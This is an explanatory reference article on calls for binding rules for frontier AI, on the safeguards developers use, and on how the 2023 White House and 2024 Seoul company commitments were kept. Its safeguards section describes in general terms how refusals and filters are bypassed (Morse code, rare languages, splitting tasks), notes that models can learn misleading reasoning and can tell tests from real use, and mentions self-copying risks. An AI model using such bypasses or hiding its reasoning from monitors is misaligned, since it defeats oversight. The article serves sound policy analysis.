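# Calls for binding rules on advanced AI, and the safeguards companies and militaries use

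## What researchers asked for and what safeguards are

Since 2023, groups of AI researchers have repeatedly asked companies and governments to put the most capable AI systems under common, binding rules. They wanted danger limits fixed in advance, testing by outsiders, and a duty to hold back when a system passes a limit. Companies and military agencies have mostly responded with public pledges, safety policies that the companies write for themselves, and internal directives. These measures meet the researchers' requests to varying degrees.

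A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in March 2023 but would not count as one now. The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, which may be the developer itself, a customer or a military agency. Developers also use their own models inside the company, before or without public release, which is called internal deployment. A rule that applies only at release does not cover it.

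Alignment is how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of a model, or unintended action by it, less likely or less harmful. A well-aligned model still needs safeguards, because a model that does exactly what a criminal user intends is dangerous.

### The kinds of safeguard

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the technical safeguards now in use. More than 100 experts contributed to the review, whose mandate dates from a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The review found that developers have a range of useful tools but still cannot fully prevent a model from helping with well-known, openly criminal requests.

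Most safeguards start with training the model to refuse harmful requests. The model has already learned from a vast body of text, including harmful material. Human annotators rate its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they rate highly. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, teaches a chatbot to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. Developers also use adversarial training, in which testers write attacks meant to get past the refusal and the model is trained on them. Together, these methods stop plain harmful requests from ordinary users.

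Refusals can fail because they are learned tendencies, and a request unlike anything in training may not trigger one. Researchers have got past refusals by writing the request in Morse code or in a language that is rare in the training data. A user can also split a task into harmless-looking pieces. In an example that Bengio and colleagues constructed, a user asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an older car and in another which wires to touch together, and neither question looks like car theft. Many leading models now resist most of the known tricks, but people keep finding new ones, and one crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on such models. Training on human ratings can also teach a model to flatter, because people like agreement.

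A developer can also remove dangerous material, such as virology papers, from the training data before training starts. This seems to work better for removing a broad field of knowledge than for preventing a narrow behaviour. Sorting such large datasets is costly and error-prone.

Filters are separate programs that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and block what looks harmful. They can catch a dangerous answer when the model fails to refuse, and Bengio and colleagues rate them as very effective against accidental harm and misuse. They need extra computing power, and some attacks get through. Cutting a task into pieces can get past both filters and refusals because each piece looks harmless alone.

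Developers look for that kind of pattern by monitoring how people use the model for signs of malice, and they close the accounts of offenders. Some misuse is still hard to detect, and closing accounts can shut out researchers who probe models to make them safer. Software or staff can also monitor the model itself by reading the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This helps to spot faults, but the written reasoning is unreliable. If a developer trains a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, the model can learn to mislead.

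Under restricted access, a developer offers a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to users it has vetted. This keeps out casual misusers, but it depends on good vetting and on nobody stealing a vetted user's login. It does not limit what the developer's staff or the model itself can do during internal deployment.

The safeguards described so far all depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it with no filters or monitoring. The thief can also try to disable its refusals directly, since researchers have shown that simple modifications to a model are enough to get around its safeguards. Protecting the weights is ordinary computer security, but the target is unusually valuable and the attacker may be a foreign intelligence service. It doesn't help when developers publish the weights,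 as some do, and Bengio and colleagues see fundamental limits to how well anyone can safeguard such open-weight models.

Isolation matters most during testing, when nobody yet knows what a model can do. Testers place the model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to have no connection to the outside world, so that a harmful action affects only the sandbox. But testers may open a connection for tasks that need one, or leave one open by mistake when they set up the sandbox. Tests have also become harder to trust because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

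The last kind of safeguard is human approval, in which the system proposes an action and a person confirms it. Some safety-critical uses require it. But people tend to accept what a machine suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. And a person who must check thousands of fast decisions either slows the system down or stops checking.

Because each safeguard can fail, Bengio and colleagues say that preventing some harms may require several layers of safeguards at once, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but refusals and filters partly fail for the same reason. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still at a relatively high rate. There is little evidence on how safeguards perform in everyday use, and developers differ widely in how much they disclose. Outsiders have to take much of what developers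 say on trust, and most of the people calling for common rules want to change that.

### The calls of 2023 to 2025

The earliest of them, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors; failing that, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and the signatories did not explain how anyone would establish it for a computer program. They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large concentrations of computing power, and liability for harm. They did not ask for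 a halt to AI development in general.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names a week later, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total has since reached 31,810. The letter was organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology. In its FAQ, the institute (2023) admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before publication, and said that some genuine signatories did not fully agree with the letter.

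The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, of 30 May 2023, is one sentence long. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of the leading companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed. The statement proposes no specific measures, which probably helps explain how rivals could agree on it and also means that no signatory can violate it.

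Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) proposed a far more detailed programme in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper with 25 authors that circulated in October 2023 and appeared in the journal *Science* on 20 May 2024. They noted that companies were spending heavily on making AI more capable, while only an estimated 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. They asked companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Their main proposal for regulation was strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches a stated milestone and relax if progress slows, so that people who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on the rule.

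The other requests put the burden of proof on the developer. Before taking a high-risk step, a company would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system will not cross certain red lines. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already do this. From the start of development, outside auditors would have on-site access to the model's inner workings and permission to retrain it experimentally. Governments would require incident reporting and whistleblower protection. For exceptionally capable systems, they would also be ready to license development, halt it, and require security that withstands state-level hackers. Bengio and colleagues asked companies to make "if-then" commitments to cover the period before such laws existed. Each company would specify the measures it would take if tests found particular abilities in its systems, and independent reviewers would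 scrutinise these commitments.

The limits of testing were the reason for so much caution. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot reliably show that the model lacks one, because a slightly different setting or later training may bring the ability out. Anyone who relies on a passed test therefore needs a wide safety margin.

By 2024 the phrase "red lines" had become the common name for limits of this sort. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a forum with Chinese and American scientists, used it in the title of its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, took the idea to the United Nations on 22 September 2025. It urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by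 the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and more than 90 organisations have now signed it. The individual signatories include 15 Nobel or Turing laureates, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The organisers offer examples of red lines without endorsing any. One would bar AI from nuclear launch decisions, and another would forbid systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The organisers outline enforcement through a treaty, national licensing and audits, and an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Their account of progress lists six workshops in the first six months and contact with diplomats from over twenty countries, but no agreement. The deadline is less than three months away.

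The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went furthest, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (22 October 2025) reported that the first signatories ranged from Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon. One page of the institute's website gives 71,390 signatures and another 134,015. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the prohibition was not a ban in the usual sense but "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

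The organisers have published two definitions of the superintelligence they want prohibited. The statement's preamble describes it as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin, who wrote the institute's press release, requires only that it outperform all humans on most such tasks, so a system could meet the second definition well before the first. The release also cites a poll by the institute in which 64 per cent of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for scientific agreement on safety and 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll figures in the release do not establish this, because people who do not support the status quo may be undecided.

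### What followed the request for a pause

OpenAI responded publicly within weeks. On 13 April 2023, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that his company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", according to Gizmodo, and he called an earlier draft of the letter "sort of silly" for claiming that it was. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports that he also criticised the letter for omitting other things OpenAI was building on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues. His statement about GPT-5 covered one company's plans for one model, while the signatories had requested a public, verifiable pause by all key actors.

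When the six months ran out, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023) of much talk and many photo opportunities but "not enough action". A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up". Aguirre runs the institute, which organised the letter, so he is not a neutral source, but independent figures are consistent with his account. By 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It estimates about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3, some 22 times as much. When the group has to infer such numbers from test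 scores, they are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is far too little to account for that difference. The list has no training dates, so it cannot show what each company was doing between March and September 2023, but it does show that the scale of training kept growing afterwards.

The letter's other requests made somewhat more progress. Aguirre counted as progress a US executive order that directed developers to share safety test results with the government, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. None of these was the shared, independently audited protocol, which he listed among the measures he called "more urgent than ever". All three came after the letter, but so did a great deal of other public alarm about AI, which makes it hard to say whether the letter caused any of them.

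### Five elements

The calls range from one sentence to a full regulatory programme, but most of their content falls into five elements. The list is this reference's own summary.

1. Limits fixed in advance. Someone names the dangerous ability, and what follows from it, before a model reaches it. The automatic triggers in *Science* and the red lines of 2025 are both of this type. The pause letter used a cruder limit, the power of GPT-4.
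2. Testing by outsiders. People whom the developer does not control examine the model or audit the safeguards, with enough access to find what the developer missed.
3. A duty to hold back. If a model passes a limit, the developer must delay, restrict or stop, whatever its competitors do.
4. Security and isolation. The developer protects the weights from thieves and keeps dangerous models from reaching outside systems. Bengio and colleagues were specific about security. Neither they nor the signatories of the pause letter and the two calls of 2025 spelled out isolation during tests, which an open letter of October 2026 made a request of its own.
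5. Disclosure of results and incidents. Regulators, and where possible the public, learn what the tests found and what went wrong.

Some requests fall outside the five elements, mainly those for legal liability, public funding for safety research and public consent to superintelligence. In practice, one element can be present without another. For example, a company can publish extensive test results without accepting any duty to act on them, and a government can order a halt without an independent way to know when one is needed. In 2026, a later letter, "Pacing the Frontier", returned to the duty to hold back.

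### Researchers who think the calls mistaken

Many researchers never signed the pause letter, and some objected publicly. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, whose 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* is listed first in the letter's notes, responded within days in a joint statement. They argued that the letter drew attention to imagined future minds and away from harms companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the spread of synthetic media. They also wanted regulation, but of present conduct, with companies required to document and disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do.

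Bengio and colleagues reply that addressing present or future risks is "not a question of either/or", because the two often share mechanisms and solutions. That seems right for audits, liability and incident reports, since a regulator who can inspect a model for one purpose can inspect it for another. The argument is weaker for attention and political effort, which are limited. It also does little to defend a six-month pause on larger models, which would not have affected any system already on sale.

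The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the extinction warning was a marketing ploy. The suspicion is understandable when the people selling a product say it could end the world. It has some force against the one-sentence statement, which required nothing of the company heads who signed it, but much less against the programme in *Science*, which was written mostly by academics and would expose companies to licensing, inspection and lawsuits.

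A more basic objection is that the extreme risks are speculative, and that rules written for them will be bad rules. The advocates concede part of this. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in *Science* a lack of consensus about how exactly such risks arise and how to manage them. The 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The advocates still favor acting, arguing that being unprepared is far worse than preparing too soon, and that a rule triggered only by a dangerous ability imposes little burden if that ability never appears. But that burden depends on where regulators set the trigger. Setting it too low would impose the full burden on harmless systems, and the weakness of current tests makes this more likely because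 uncertain results call for wide margins.

Evidence that AI can be misused has grown since 2023. Companies now report that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. This evidence does not show that humans will lose control of AI, which is the part of the warning that sceptics doubt most.

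In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry instead that strict controls on who may build or hold powerful models would concentrate power. Society would come to depend on a few companies and models, and a flaw in one model would spread everywhere. They prefer to strengthen the defences of whatever an attacker might target. The two camps overlap, since both men contributed to the 2026 review, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a member of the writing group.

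Bengio and colleagues also fear that a few powerful actors will control AI. They would exempt small, predictable models and low-risk academic research, and reserve the closest scrutiny for the few systems trained on billion-dollar supercomputers. The exemption helps universities and small firms, but it does less for competition at the top of the market, where a licence that only the richest developers can afford to obtain would also protect them from newcomers.

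## The 2023 White House commitments, scored

On 21 July 2023, four months after the pause letter, the Biden administration announced that it had secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House called them an important first step and grouped them under safety, security and trust. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced a further round on 12 September, with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, after launching its Apple Intelligence features.

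In plain words, the companies promised to:

1. have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, which is called red-teaming, and cover weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias;
2. work toward sharing information about dangerous abilities and attacks on safeguards with governments and each other;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models;
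4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests;
7. support research on risks to society, including bias, privacy and harm to children;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and help students, workers and citizens to understand the technology.

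Only some of these commitments are precise enough to check. An outsider can find out whether a company pays for reports of flaws (a "bug bounty"), labels its images or has published its test results. The promise on weights is also fairly exact. The September text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) requires companies to give access only to staff whose jobs require it and to run a programme to detect insider threats, but outsiders cannot see whether they do. The red-teaming promise lists the risks to test for but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Companies also "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy, which is so vague that it is hard to imagine what would count as a breach.

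Even a promise that can be checked may require little of a company. A year after the commitments, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, told Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that a bug bounty could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, from their bounties.

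The commitments contain parts of three of the five elements in the researchers' calls: testing that involves outsiders, security for model weights, and disclosure. They set no limits in advance and impose no duty to hold back. The preamble mentions a duty to make products safe before release, but the companies never agreed what test result would stop a release. Ee and O'Brien pointed out this omission in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023). They also noted that the companies promised to release weights "only when intended" without agreeing how to decide, and that the promise to label AI content did not cover text.

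### How the study worked

The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Melissa Heikkilä, a journalist at MIT Technology Review, asked the seven July signatories after a year what they had done, and six answered. As late as December 2024, someone preparing a Brennan Center for Justice report (2025) emailed Amazon's press office to ask about its progress. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made the fullest check, scoring all 16 signatories.

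Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from their wording. A company got a yes if its published documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and a no if they fell short or the search found none. The researchers accepted only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, so press reports and leaks did not count. For indicators tied to a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

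Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators took 480 judgements. Two of the four researchers made each judgement separately, with a supporting quotation, and they agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but with yes-or-no answers split about evenly, two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. All four researchers discussed the remaining cases until they agreed. They blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments.

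A score is the share of indicators marked yes. OpenAI's score for protecting weights, for example, is based on three indicators. OpenAI earned one yes for describing secure research environments built to protect weights, and another for describing an internal service that controls which employees can reach sensitive resources, including weights. The researchers found no evidence of a programme to detect insider threats, so OpenAI scored two out of three, or 66.7 per cent. Anthropic also scored 66.7 per cent, but with a different pair of indicators. It had mentioned an insider-risk programme, but its access policy did not refer specifically to weights.

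The overall score works the same way across all 30 indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and bug bounties have two, so public reporting counts more than three times as much.

### The scores

OpenAI came first with 25 of 30, or 83.3 per cent, ahead of Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple came last with 4 of 30, or 13.3 per cent. The average was 53.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues give the average as 52 per cent in the abstract on the conference website, 54 in the conference paper's abstract and 53 in the longer version's abstract, which they last revised in September 2025. If each commitment counts equally, however many indicators it has, the average falls to 49 per cent.

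The detailed scores in the longer version by Wang and colleagues give this picture for each commitment:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Protecting weights | 3 | 23% | 10 |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 0 |
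| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Social problems and education | 3 | 35% | 5 |

The study is best known for a different figure on protecting weights, an average of 17 per cent with 11 companies at zero. The figures differ because of how Palantir is scored. It sells data-analysis software and, as far as the researchers know, trains no frontier model. With Palantir at zero, the companies have 8 of 48 possible points, or 17 per cent. In the detailed scores, Palantir receives all three points by default, raising the total to 11 of 48, or 23 per cent, and leaving ten companies at zero. Protecting weights has the lowest score either way.

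Default points also account for most of the highest score, which was for marking AI-generated sound and images. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that makes either, and each received all four points. Without those 32 judgements, the companies met 224 of the remaining 448, exactly half. The eight companies that do make sound or images still averaged about 84 per cent for marking them, so the score is high even without the default points. Many of these companies follow an industry standard for recording where a picture came from.

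The July signatories averaged 69.0 per cent and the September signatories 44.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business was already closer to what the commitments describe. The two-month difference in signing is unlikely to explain the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months to publish before the cut-off. Inflection is the exception among the July signatories, with 36.7 per cent. Apple had less than six months, which partly explains its low score.

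Scores differ even more between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4 per cent, against 40.7 per cent for the other ten companies. Part of that gap comes from the scoring method, since the researchers awarded two of the 30 points, under information sharing, for membership itself. Those two points account for 6.7 percentage points, which leaves most of the gap unexplained by the method.

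### From a low score to a broken promise

A "no" in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept it and published nothing. IBM and Nvidia, for instance, both sell security services to clients and probably protect their own models in the same way, but both scored zero on securing model weights because neither had clearly said so.

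Some of the commitments also fit some signatories poorly. Palantir had no frontier weights to guard. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so its promise to protect unreleased weights matters only until it releases them. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving such different companies the same list, and recommend tailoring future commitments to each company or to its role in the supply chain.

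Companies can also have a good reason for secrecy, since a detailed public account of how they guard their weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so others could disclose more. This seems right at the level of detail the study required, because a company can state that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme works.

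Their broader defence is that the commitments implied openness. The companies made them publicly and had advocated transparency, and one stated aim was to earn the public's trust, which is difficult if nobody can see the safeguards. This argument justifies expecting disclosure but does not make silence a breach. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that only the promise of public reports obliged companies to publish anything.

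A missing document is therefore stronger evidence of failure on that promise than on any other. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing safety evaluations. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had published safety results but missed the point because the results did not cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The commitment mentions dangerous capabilities as an example of what to report, so this reading is strict but defensible. The zeros on bug bounties are also hard to excuse, because a reward for reporting flaws is of little use if the people who might find them don't know about it.

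High scores need the same caution. OpenAI earned all three points for red-teaming, two based on its published report on o1 and the third for setting up a network of outside experts to test its models. A few months before o1 came out, OpenAI had rushed the internal testing of another model, GPT-4o, through in a week, according to a Washington Post article cited by Transformer. "We basically failed at the process," a whistleblower told the newspaper. A yes for red-teaming means that a company tested for the listed risks, but not necessarily that the testers had enough time or that anyone acted on what they found.

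The two checks disagree about whether OpenAI's bug bounty covered problems with its models. Stein-Perlman said in 2024 that it excluded them. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bounties, partly because it had extended the programme to include them. They cite an OpenAI document from 2023, so the assessors probably read the same programme differently. The checks agree on other points, including that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. Meta told Transformer that it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a step towards self-copying.

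Wang and colleagues were lenient where the wording was vague. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores thus understate what companies do in private and probably overstate how well they do it. They measure fairly well how much of the promised conduct an outsider could confirm at the end of 2024, which was about half.

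### Compliance and cause

The study measures whether companies kept their commitments, as far as public documents reveal it. A company that kept a commitment may have done the same without making one. The study cannot show that the commitments caused any of the practices it found, because it has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that made no commitments.

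Some of those practices probably predate the commitments. The law firm Slaughter and May wrote in *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* that the companies would be testing their models before release anyway, and that several already published some information about them. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which companies also do to advertise their models.

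The researchers' method also counts conduct from before the companies signed. Their automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first signing, and some evidence is older still. Two of Meta's points, for a climate research partnership and a free course, rest on documents from 2022, and Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on one from 2019. Such documents are fair evidence that a company does what it promised, but they cannot show that it does so because of the promise.

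Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the July announcement, as Ee and O'Brien noted. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models. The commitments may have encouraged both steps. But founding an industry association usually takes longer than five days, so the companies had probably planned the forum alongside the commitments. The testing agreements may also have had other causes, including the wider public alarm about AI in 2023.

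A better test would apply the same 30 indicators to documents from before July 2023 and to companies that never signed, such as xAI. If the signatories had improved more than the others, that would be some evidence that the commitments had an effect. It would not be conclusive, because the White House approached leading companies that already had safety teams and reputations to protect. Wang and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for future commitments, in which each company would report within six months what it had done about each promise, so that outsiders could judge whether anything had changed as a result. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments to its actions, though the researchers do not treat the page as proof that the company has met them.

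### After the change of administration

In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the voluntary commitments. The companies had said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they did not end when the president changed. The change did remove the officials who had asked for the commitments and promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. By then many of the same companies had made further promises at a summit in Seoul, and in 2026 the White House agreed to a new accord with six of them.

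Wang and colleagues stopped collecting documents three weeks before Biden left office, so all their scores date from when the administration that had asked for the commitments was still in power. No comparable scoring covers the years since.

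## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to set danger limits and to hold back if those limits would be exceeded, neither of which the White House commitments had required ten months earlier. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Nine of them had also made the White House commitments. The other seven included Elon Musk's xAI and firms from France, China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

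Each company agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The AGORA database of AI policies holds the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to name, with examples, the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it would keep risks below them and what it would do if a model reached one. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk low enough.

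Yoshua Bengio particularly welcomed this promise to halt but said formal regulation would have to back it up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The companies kept a good deal of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. Outside testing is optional, since a company need only explain how outsiders are involved "if at all". A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

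The idea of a safety framework was about a year old by then. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, traces the idea to its own 2023 proposal, which a company first tried out that September. The idea is close to the "if-then" commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues requested the same autumn, but it doesn't include the independent reviewers they wanted.

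### One danger, from threshold to release

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a current example. Google published this version, 3.1, on 17 April 2026. It covers the models of the company's laboratory, Google DeepMind, and deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or undermine human control.

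Google's main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the one for weapons if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model that raised the chance of an attack killing 100,000 people by 0.1 percentage points would add 100 expected deaths. Google gives no figure for "severe", so outsiders cannot tell whether this hypothetical model would reach the threshold. Even a precise figure might not help much, because Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) acknowledges that the company's estimates of harm are highly uncertain.

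Since April, Google has also had a lower threshold, a Tracked Capability Level, for help that could lead to "significant but not severe" harm. A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomed this addition in the newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk, 2026) because it makes Google act earlier. The writer complained that Google does not explain how to tell significant harm from severe harm.

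Before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, Google checks the model against each threshold with what it calls early warning evaluations, which measure dangerous abilities in the chosen scenarios. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that a determined user would add, because testing the model without them could miss some of its abilities. A model may also improve between rounds of tests, so Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the critical level. For later versions, Google first checks whether the model has improved enough to need another full assessment. It may skip the full assessment for a small release to trusted testers.

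If the model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and writes a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level, it may include changing the alert threshold. This can be sensible if the threshold was set too low. An outsider who sees only the new threshold cannot tell whether the old one was too low or was giving a useful warning.

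One of the two kinds of safeguard protects the model's weights. For the weapons threshold, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals to a level defined by the research institute RAND. Possible measures include background checks, specialist insider-risk teams and a 24-hour response team. Google recommends no higher level for this threshold because the people who would gain most from the model's help are unlikely to be able to steal it.

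The other kind limits what users can do with the model. It may include further training to refuse certain requests, monitoring, identity checks and rewards for people who report flaws. Google then tests how easily an attacker could get around these measures and estimates the remaining risk. For a model at the critical level, it also writes a safety case, as the researchers had requested. The framework sets the threshold in advance but not the measures, which Google says it may choose only when a model reaches that threshold.

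In the last step, Google decides whether to release the model outside the company, which it will do only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. That body may consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get the model and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It may also consider competitors. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.

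This last point has some merit, because an attacker could use the other company's model, and holding back Google's would then protect few people. But if every company reasons this way, the weakest safeguards on the market become the standard for all, without any company breaking its framework. The researchers wanted a duty to hold models back regardless of what competitors do, which Google has not accepted.

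For weapons and other misuse, Google applies the framework's limits on users only to outside release, not to internal deployment or further development. It argues that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by its own staff. Google says the process will prevent the deployment of models with unacceptable risk, but it does not repeat the Seoul promise to stop developing such models. The writer for frontierrisk noted that Google does not say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

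Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 with a 217-page safety report. The report's central finding, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, was that Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. Google added safeguards and at first released the model only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. The US government also received early access. Four weeks later, Google released its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to a similarly small group at first, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Carbon, Google’s new AI model*.

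Google gave misuse by hackers as its reason for restricting Argon. Its visible safeguard against biological weapons was training the model to refuse related requests. The biological weapons threshold therefore led to tests and safeguards, but there is no clear sign that it delayed the release. The blogger also found many of the published scores hard to interpret. He thought the three leading companies had made reasonable decisions so far, but complained that "no one is willing to commit to anything".

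### Who met the deadline

The deadline for the Seoul commitments was 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, published grades for all sixteen companies. Ten of them, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, according to its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, but it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their users.

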